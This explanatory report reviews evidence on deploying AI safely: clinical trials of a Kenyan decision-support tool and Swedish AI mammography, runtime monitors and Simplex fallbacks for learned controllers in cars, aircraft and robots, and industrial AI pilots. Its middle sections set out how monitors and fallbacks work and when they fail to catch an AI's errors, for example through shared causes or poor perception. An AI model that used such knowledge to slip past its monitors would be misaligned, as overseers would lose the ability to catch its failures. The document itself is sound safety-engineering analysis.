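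The trial recorded 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and the reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. With no such event among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 1,560 for the rate of serious harm caused by the tool. Penda's clinics record around 400,000 visits a year, so a tool that caused serious harm at that rate would injure more than 250 people annually, and the trial could still have missed it.

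Even this bound holds only if the reviewers would recognise a harm the tool caused. Recognising it is fairly easy if the model recommends a dangerous dose. But if the model shows a green mark and the officer therefore doesn't look further, the records may contain nothing linking the tool to what happened later.

Comparing the groups avoids the problem of attribution but is less precise. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have prevented most such events or nearly doubled them. Agweyu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

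The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate is far too high for the tool to act without a clinician, but the clinicians were an imperfect check. The panel considered their decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

### A trial with a clear benefit

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested AI on a narrower task, with about eleven times as many participants. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. In MASAI's intervention group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

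*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%. Their reading workload fell by 44%, with no significant rise in false positives.

Some small tumours would never have caused trouble, so detecting more cancers does not always help patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that appear before the next round or within two years of the last one. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

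This does not prove that AI support reduced interval cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method could be and still be acceptable. They set the limit at 20%, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just within it, at 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the difference in sensitivity came from the extra detections, so if many of those tumours were harmless, the figures would overstate the improvement. Most of them were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the European experts take as a sign of real benefit.

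Screening that is at least as good with fewer readings is still a clear gain, much clearer than anything in the Kenyan results. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but few visits for a cough or fever have such a definite answer. The Swedish system also took over part of the readers' work, so it could be worthwhile even if it didn't improve anyone's health.

The result applies most directly to the software tested, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This looks like an improvement, but updating the software in a clinic also changes which women get a second reader. AI Consult's trial has the same limitation because it used a GPT-4o release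 that newer models surpassed long ago.

### Other trials in primary care

Two reviews from October 2026 suggest that the Kenyan trial's uncertain result is typical of primary care. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) found ten studies, published up to the end of 2025, of AI systems that clinicians used with real patients. A system that reads electrocardiograms raised new diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. A system that searches records for signs of dementia did not increase diagnoses when used alone. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit.

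Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, used different criteria and found 11 studies. They rated the risk of bias as high in every experiment and serious or critical in the other studies. Only two studies had specified safety outcomes in advance. None of the 11 reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so readers can't tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice or from good advice that clinicians didn't follow. The Kenyan trial is better on both counts, but it appeared too late to be included in either review.

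### Widening use in stages

No affordable trial can rule out rare harm, so hospitals and clinics limit how many people an undiscovered fault could affect. They start with an audit or a silent trial, continue with a small group of trained staff, and then run a trial before wider use. A fault that appears only under real workload can then surface while few patients are exposed. At Penda, responses slowed badly when many officers used the tool at once, a problem that testing before the launch had not revealed.

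Penda did not always follow this order. Officers used the first version in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024, when the main safety evidence was the audit of 100 cases. A later review covered only one of the tool's four modes. If harmful advice was as common in all 36,670 consultations as in that review, about 2,900 of them included harmful advice.

During a trial, an independent safety board can examine the results while the researchers remain blinded. The board for the AI Consult trial reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, pausing or ending the study. About 500 of those patients would have been in the AI group. Even if none of them had been harmed, the board could have ruled out only harms affecting more than about one patient in 170. Sánchez describes a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in the MASAI trial. Screening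 detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, enough to show that detection had not declined.

Some trials also fix a stopping rule in advance. In *Oral Amoxicillin Versus Benzyl Penicillin for Severe Pneumonia Among Kenyan Children*, researchers planned one check about halfway through and would have halted recruitment if the difference between the drugs had a P value of 0.001 or less. This threshold is much stricter than the usual 0.05 because each extra look at the data raises the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real one. The AI Consult trial had no such rule for effectiveness, on the grounds that the tool only advised clinicians. That is a weak reason to treat the tool more leniently than a drug, given how often clinicians adopted harmful advice from its first version.

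Mateen is working to introduce the tool in other countries. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher at Kenyatta National Hospital who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that "oversight has to stay active" even for approved systems. Wider use could supply the missing evidence if clinics received the tool in random order, with those still waiting as a control group. In the earlier study, about 46% of Penda's visits met the criteria and had the patient's consent. At that rate, Penda's clinics alone would reach 139,000 visits in about nine months, though someone would still have to follow up with all those patients.

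## Engineering tests of automatic monitors and fallbacks

A clinician has time to read an AI tool's advice before acting on it, but a self-driving car or a fighter jet may need correcting within a fraction of a second. Engineers therefore use runtime assurance, in which a runtime monitor switches from the complex controller to a simpler one that they have checked thoroughly.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that runtime assurance is attractive for AI mainly because its safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers can retrain a neural network without repeating the proof for the parts that guard it. Hobbs and colleagues add that runtime assurance should supplement confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

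### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the airliner as running a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

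Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. A neural network normally does the balancing. The system repeats these steps every few thousandths of a second:

1. Sensors measure the angles of the pendulum and the arm, and the software works out how fast each is moving.
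2. The neural network calculates a command for the motor.
3. The monitor calculates how close the pendulum is to the point where the simple controller could no longer save it.
4. If the pendulum is within that limit, the motor receives the network's command. If it is outside the limit, or the network's answer is late, the motor receives the simple controller's command.
5. The simple controller stays in charge until the pendulum is nearly upright, and then the network takes over again.

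Engineers call the states from which the backup can always recover the recovery region. Nesti and colleagues approximated it with a formula. If x lists the two angles and two speeds, and P is a table of numbers calculated from a model of the pendulum, the region contains every state for which

$$x^{T} P x < 1$$

The value is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the limit. The monitor returns control to the network only when the value falls below 0.1, because a single threshold could make the two controllers alternate rapidly. The calculation takes less than half a microsecond. When the researchers pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, the simple controller brought it back near balance, and the network took over again.

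### Why the switch has to come early

A car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. A monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still prevent an accident, not just whether one has happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that a car's backup is to brake hard. A car moving at speed v and slowing at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. But if the monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller might accelerate between checks, the car could be two metres closer and slightly faster by the next check. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking when the obstacle is about 28 metres away.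 On a wet road that halves the braking force, it has to switch at about 54 metres, so a monitor designed for dry roads would act far too late.

For the same reason, a monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the present one. Nesti and colleagues point out that one bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recovery region was cautious. The omission never caused a failure in their experiments and was reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it would not be reasonable for a car with passengers.

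For an aircraft, the recovery region is too complicated to write down in advance. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead had the monitor simulate the backup manoeuvre from wherever the aircraft happened to be. Let h measure the margin to the nearest limit, with negative values for a violation, and let φ(θ, x) be the state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre. The present state x is safe if

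$$\min\left\{\, h_b(\varphi(T,x)),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(\varphi(\theta,x)) \right\} \ge 0$$

The first term requires the aircraft to finish the manoeuvre, after T seconds, in a condition from which it can stay safe indefinitely, such as level flight. The second requires it to respect every limit throughout the manoeuvre. As the margin shrinks, the software gradually blends the pilot's commands with the backup's, which is less disruptive than an abrupt switch.

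The researchers tested this on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. In some, the pilot deliberately tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration or position. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time. On their own, 14 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of almost one in five, so the case for the system rests mostly on the mathematics and on how well the simulated aircraft matches the real one. The flights also tested the monitor only with a human pilot's commands, although the method would treat a neural network's commands the same way.

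In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note that a Simplex system can give the main controller only as much freedom as the backup's proven recovery region allows. If engineers can prove only a small region, the backup will often take over needlessly. For mobile robots, they propose using several backup controllers and choosing between them according to the conditions.

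### Checking what the system sees

The pendulum's sensors measure its angle directly, but a self-driving car uses neural networks to locate obstacles. If those networks miss a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on them will allow the car to drive into that person.

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own, simpler perception system. They wanted it to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch dangers in a wide range of conditions, but they concluded that a conventional design can't do all three. In a snowstorm, for example, a laser sensor picks up reflections from snowflakes. If the monitor brakes for a few nearby reflections, it will stop the car on an empty road, but if it ignores them unless they fill a tenth of the view, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

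One monitor design relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main system selects laser readings that show a clear path ahead, and the monitor only checks that the readings are genuine and close enough together to leave no gap for an obstacle. The sensor signs each reading digitally so that the main system cannot invent one, but the sensor still has to work.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), including Sha, measured how much an independent monitor can interfere with driving. Their monitor uses a conventional algorithm to group laser reflections into obstacles. Earlier work had proved that it detects any stationary obstacle tall enough for its distance, which gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. In a driving simulator, the researchers recorded an AI driver on an empty road, then replayed its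 actions with an obstacle present to simulate the AI failing to see the obstacle. They ran each combination ten times.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Harmless obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| AI driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the laser monitor | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With a laser monitor that also uses the AI's lane lines | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

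The plain monitor prevented every collision but stopped the car for a harmless obstacle in nine runs out of ten. The version in the last row brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane and eases off the accelerator for those beside it. This requires it to use the AI's lane lines, which safety standards normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee against missed obstacles holds if lane detection is correct and independent of obstacle detection. They also prove that it fails if the monitor uses anything the AI's obstacle detection depends on, because one error could then cause both to fail.

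Independence is a strong assumption here because, in the experiment, a single neural network produced both the lane lines and the obstacle detections from the same camera and laser data. Low sun or a bad software update might easily corrupt both.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Some tasks, such as recognising a runway in a photograph, have no simple equivalent that a second component could perform. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, found that the correct answer is usually unavailable while the system is working. Engineers therefore look for indirect signs of trouble.

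In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic monitors on a neural network that finds the runway during landing. An operating-limits monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted approach. An unfamiliar-input monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges with the training images. A model monitor looked for unusual patterns in the network's internal signals.

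The researchers trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 others that showed different runways. It made an error on 20.2% of the test images, under a strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The last column of the table follows from their results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs rejected | Error rate in the images that remain |
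|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating limits | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model's internal signals | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Discarding 41% of the images at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The output that passed all three checks was therefore only slightly more reliable than the output with no monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too much to be ready for safety-critical use.

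These monitors were deliberately simple, and better ones exist. An aircraft also takes many pictures during an approach, so losing some of them is acceptable. The operating-limits monitor is working as intended when it rejects an image from outside the permitted approach, even if the network's output is correct.

The unfamiliar-input monitor did better when the researchers damaged the images, but only for some kinds of damage. It rejected every image with strong random noise, which was appropriate because the network was wrong on 82% of them. In moderate fog, the monitor rejected 79% of images, although the network was wrong on only 26%. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only 16% of those errors. The network can be wrong on an image that looks ordinary by all four measures and right on one that looks unusual.

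Another approach is to estimate how uncertain the network is. Its own confidence score is a poor guide because the score is often very high even when the answer is wrong. Engineers can instead train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning, although networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. They can also use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a margin around each answer wide enough to include the truth in, say, 95% of cases. The 95% holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set the margin, so it is least dependable when conditions change.

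### Finding the conditions to exclude

Engineers can also use field data to identify the conditions in which a network performs poorly and keep the system out of them. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the conditions within the operating limits into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. They tested the method on a network that detects people and vehicles in street scenes.

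The network found 65% of 24,650 pedestrians overall and 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues estimate the detection rate in that fog at 25%, because their method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count to keep a handful of cases from producing an extreme estimate. The network missed the only truck in their data on a foggy night, and the method gives a detection rate of 33% instead of zero.

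With only 22 pedestrians, the true rate in fog could plausibly be from about 8% to 45%. Even the top of that range is well below the overall figure, so a carmaker would have good reason to exclude fog at dawn and dusk until it had collected more data. The problem would not have been visible in a pooled score, because 22 cases barely affect an average over 24,650.

The car then has to recognise fog. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some clear-day results as foggy, the estimate for fog rose most easily because there was so little real evidence to outweigh the mistakes.

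### When one cause disables both

Suppose a controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the two are independent, a dangerous failure gets past the monitor once in a million hours. But suppose that 10% of the controller's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog thick enough to defeat both a camera and a laser. If λ is the controller's failure rate, β the share of failures with a shared cause, and m the share of the other failures that the monitor misses, then

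$$\text{combined rate} = \lambda\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m] = \frac{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.01}{10{,}000}$$

The result is one failure in about 92,000 hours, which is eleven times worse.

| Failures with a shared cause | Other failures the monitor misses | Hours between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 92,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 500,000 |

When the main system and its monitor fail together mostly because of shared causes, making the monitor ten times better hardly helps, while making those causes ten times rarer reduces joint failures more than fivefold. Engineers therefore often gain more from a monitor that differs from the main system than from a more accurate one.

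In the runway experiment, the network and its model monitor failed from a shared cause. The model monitor caught 20% of errors on ordinary images but only 6% under the strongest noise, because the noise that caused the network's errors also distorted the internal signals the monitor used. The unfamiliar-input monitor, which used only the image, rejected all of the images with the strongest noise.

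Nesti and colleagues separated the neural network from its monitor in a second system, a small wheeled robot. The neural network ran in one section of the computer, with the camera and an internet connection, while the monitor ran in another, with the laser sensor and no internet access. Both sections were on the same chip, and the neural network also used the laser's distance readings, so a power cut or a faulty laser could still affect both.

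It's hard to measure how often shared causes occur. By the rule of three, showing that they account for less than 1% of failures would require about 300 dangerous controller failures, all caught by the monitor. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that means 3 million hours of operation. Researchers can produce failures much faster by injecting them, as Bansal and colleagues did when they replayed the AI driver's actions. But those faults affected only the AI driver, so they couldn't have affected the laser monitor. The experiment shows that the monitor works when a fault is confined to the AI, but it doesn't measure how often real faults are confined to the AI.

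### Choosing the fallback

A car can usually stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping is more dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. A car therefore needs at least one other option, such as continuing slowly to a safe place. Nesti and colleagues used a simple controller that slowed their robot in stages as it approached an obstacle, limiting its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopping it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the robot, the system triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. A person then had to confirm that the network could resume.

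An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its fallback has to be a maneuver. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts when a fighter is about to hit the ground, then rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

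The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The system backs up a human pilot rather than an AI, but it shows that a fallback can work in service when one simple manoeuvre is right in almost every emergency. Cars have no manoeuvre that applies as widely as climbing away from the ground does for aircraft.

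A ventilator must keep working too, because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may die within minutes if it stops. If the software that adjusts the breathing pattern fails, a suitable fallback is to deliver breaths at a fixed rate and sound an alarm. This is worse care than the adjusted pattern, but it gives staff time to respond. An alarm alone would not be enough, either on a ventilator or in a car, where drivers can need many seconds to take over.

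Unnecessary fallbacks can also hurt people. Suppose a car's monitor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks. The car will then brake needlessly about once every three hours. If one needless stop in 10,000 causes a crash, for example because the driver behind is too close, false alarms will cause a crash about every 28,000 hours. That is over three times as often as the controller's failures get past the monitor in the example above, even when 10% of those failures have a shared cause. The monitor would still be worth having, because the unguarded controller fails every 10,000 hours, but reducing false alarms would save more people than catching more failures.

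### What mathematical proof can cover

If engineers could prove that a neural network never makes a dangerous error, it would not need a monitor or fallback. They have come closest to such proofs with small networks. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, which advises a drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or reports that it is clear of conflict. The original version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table.

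Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017). Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once you fix which units are active, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. But there are about 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive units, so their program has to rule out huge groups of them at once. It then either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. They proved, for example, that over a stated range of distances and speeds, the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

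It helped that the networks were small and that their inputs had clear meanings. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so engineers could state exactly what it must never do, which they cannot do for a network that reads pixels.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026, verification tools could handle networks of the size that robots use for control and perception, including some that label every part of an image. Researchers have also verified a neural controller for emergency braking together with a model of the car it controls. For image networks, the proofs often show that small changes to a picture will not change the answer, which is of little use if the original answer was wrong.

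Zheng and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to verify a realistic learned system completely, from sensors to actions, and Bansal and colleagues say the same of the large networks that drive cars. Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers prove what they can about the smaller parts and the connections between them, and use a Simplex system to guard the whole. They think language models could help draft the rules for monitors if an independent program checks each rule.

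Monitors also cannot check some proven properties in use, because those properties depend on facts that no sensor measures. A proof about emergency braking may hold only if the measured distance to the car ahead is accurate to within a metre. The braking software cannot check that accuracy while the car is driving in fog, so engineers still need test data on how often the error exceeds a metre.

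## Pilot projects in plants, data centres and power networks

Chemical plants, waterworks and power grids had automatic controls and fallbacks long before machine learning, and AI is now taking over some of that control. Randomised trials like those in clinics are rare because a company may have only one distillation column of a given kind, and nobody can assign half a power grid at random to a new controller. Most of the evidence comes from engineers' guidance and from pilots, in which a company runs a system at one site for a limited time.

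A pilot shows whether a system works with real sensors, weather and staff. It rarely shows how much the AI improved results, because there is usually no comparison group. Pilots are also too short to measure rare failures. By the rule of three, 35 days without a failure are compatible with a rate of one failure every 280 hours, or about 31 a year. Companies also choose which pilots to announce and have little reason to announce those that went badly.

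### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves, but they found this too much work and asked whether the system could act alone. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that carries out its own recommendations.

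Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that uses the least energy within its safety constraints. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where the local control system carries them out.

Since operators no longer vetted each action, the designers added eight mechanisms:

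- The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Two layers of checks test every instruction, first against the operators' list of constraints in the cloud and then against the local system's own.
- A monitor watches continuously for violations of the constraints.
- If a violation occurs, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
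- The switch is gradual, to avoid sudden changes to the equipment.
- The cloud software and the data centre stay in constant communication.
- Ordinary rules for running the equipment remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The designers also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings. The second layer of checks is valuable because it still works if the cloud software goes wrong. But Gamble and Gao don't say whether the two layers use separate sensors. If both layers rely on the same stuck thermometer, both could approve a harmful instruction.

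At launch, the cooling equipment used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than it had in the past. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That is plausible, but the engineers may also have improved the software in those months, and a graph showing that data and savings both rose isn't enough to separate the two effects.

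Gamble and Gao don't report how often the monitor or an operator had to intervene, which would be more useful for judging safety. An overheated data centre also mainly costs money and interrupts services. The project is therefore better evidence about how to design safeguards than about how safe such a system is.

Google began using DeepMind's networks across its global fleet in 2016, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026), which reports a 40% reduction in cooling energy. This figure isn't directly comparable with Gamble and Gao's 30%, which refers to energy per unit of cooling. The magazine doesn't say how many sites now let the AI act without an operator's approval.

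### A distillation column in Japan

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. At a plant owned by the chemical company JSR, one column had to separate two substances with similar boiling points while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could suddenly disrupt the process. The standard automatic method, PID control, adjusts a valve according to how far a reading is from its target, how that error has built up and how fast it is changing. PID control could not handle so many disturbances, so experienced operators set the valves by hand.

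Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, had developed an algorithm for such problems with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and learns which actions score well. Trying out valve settings on a real column could be dangerous, so Yokogawa (2022) describes a more cautious route:

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and the algorithm learned to control the simulated column.
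2. They tested the resulting controller on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong.
3. They gave it live data and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were sound. This resembles a silent trial, except that the operators saw the output.
4. They connected it to the plant's control system and kept the existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and the emergency shutdown equipment.
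5. They planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

The project took 18 months, and the AI controlled the column for the last 35 days, in January and February 2022. Operators had little to do except watch, and the products were good enough to sell.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller operated for almost a year in total, with no problems observed, while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. The same controller kept working after engineers modified the plant, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, then formally adopted it. The controller used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had, though this steam is only part of the plant's energy use.

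These figures come from the seller and compare one period with an earlier one. The companies could have made a fairer comparison by switching between AI and manual control in randomly chosen weeks, so that changes in weather and raw materials evened out.

A year without a failure is much better evidence than 35 days, but it still can't rule out an underlying rate of about three failures a year. The lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 requires a safety function that works continuously to average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. A single controller would have to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure to show that it meets this limit. The case for letting the AI run the column therefore depends heavily on the interlocks and shutdown equipment around it.

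Yokogawa has since used the algorithm on a larger process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents jointly control a process that uses chemicals called amines to remove acid gases. According to Yokogawa (2025), engineers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Initial results showed that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

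In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling AI functions as a standard part of its CENTUM control system (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). This will make AI control easier to buy. But a successful test on one column is weak evidence about a different process, so each plant will still need its own simulator and checks.

### Why the shutdown system is separate

In the Japanese test, the AI took over the valves that operators had set by hand and left the emergency equipment alone. Process engineers separated routine control from emergency shutdown long before AI. The control system continuously works to keep temperature, pressure and liquid level near their targets. The shutdown system, or safety instrumented system, acts only when a reading crosses a danger limit, closing a valve or cutting off the heat. Unlike the backup in a Simplex system, it usually stops the process instead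 of taking over the controls.

If the level sensor in a tank sticks at "half full", the control system keeps filling the tank, and a shutdown system that used the same sensor would let it overflow. A separate switch near the top stops the pump whatever the cause. Engineers therefore give the shutdown system its own sensors, logic and valves as far as they can. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, covers this separation.

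The quality of the AI still matters, because a worse controller relies on the shutdown system more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shutdown system fails one in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the plant needs it once every ten years, there will be an accident about every 1,000 years. If a new AI controller pushes the process to its danger limit once a year, there will be an accident about every 100 years.

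Companies running a pilot could count how often the interlocks and shutdown system activate before and after the AI takes control. These activations are far more common than accidents, so a large change might show up within a year. Neither Yokogawa's announcements nor Gamble and Gao's article gives such a count.

An AI can therefore work inside the control system if it cannot alter the shutdown system's limits, disable it or interfere with its sensors. Yokogawa distinguishes this direct control from two more modest roles, in which the AI sets targets for the ordinary controllers that move the valves or suggests targets to an operator. A shutdown system only covers hazards that engineers foresaw and can measure. If a waterworks has no sensor for a contaminant, its shutdown system won't react when an AI lets too much of it through.

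### Official advice on where to use AI

Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven partner agencies published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), uses a scheme called the Purdue Model to group existing and possible AI applications by how close they are to the machinery.

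| Level | What works there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
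| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for planning and analysis |

The agencies note that companies typically use predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Most of the uses the agencies list give people information. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI does control equipment, they recommend using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. They also advise companies to define when the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control.

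This is less strict than requiring a person to approve every valve movement, which would have ruled out the Japanese project. Triggering the return automatically at set thresholds is safer than relying on the operator to notice, given how the drivers on the test track behaved.

Even an AI that only gives advice needs checking. The agencies give the example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and can read the plant's data but not change its settings. They list the risk that staff replace parts too early. The opposite risk, that staff replace parts too late, becomes serious if the company cuts back its ordinary inspections because it trusts the predictions. False alarms can also cause harm by shutting equipment down needlessly or distracting operators. The agencies tell companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, the same comparison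 that showed most alerts on the hospital ward were wrong.

They recommend testing first on purpose-built equipment, then on more realistic setups with real controllers connected, and only then in the working plant. They warn that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly concern office systems.

### Language models and safety decisions

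CISA and its partners are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their reasons are that a model can invent a plausible but false answer, that it may respond differently to the same readings because developers usually build in some randomness, and that its reasoning is hard to audit after an accident.

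The advice is the agencies' judgement, and they cite no control-room experiment for it. Language models have improved greatly in the year since, so they probably invent fewer answers, and developers can also reduce the randomness in their output. But a shutdown decision has to be right on the rare occasion when it matters, and no practical amount of testing can show that a large model's decision will be. A simple level switch that engineers understand completely is better for that job, even if the model is far more capable at almost everything else.

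A language model can still be useful to people making safety decisions. For example, it could help an operator find the right page in an emergency manual, provided the operator can see the original page. The benefit disappears if the model's summary leaves out a step and nobody checks.

### Power grids and failures that spread

Grid operators' papers describe AI mainly as a source of forecasts and advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator, describes systems that give control room staff recommendations in real time. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, finished a technical brochure in 2024 that presents AI as a way to help with data overload and operators' mental load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, has also examined AI in real-time operations in a white paper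 that, according to the American Public Power Association, links the interest in AI to the growing complexity of the grid.

PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, has tried several uses of AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight". These papers are useful accounts of what operators want from AI, but they don't establish how safely a grid would run under AI control.

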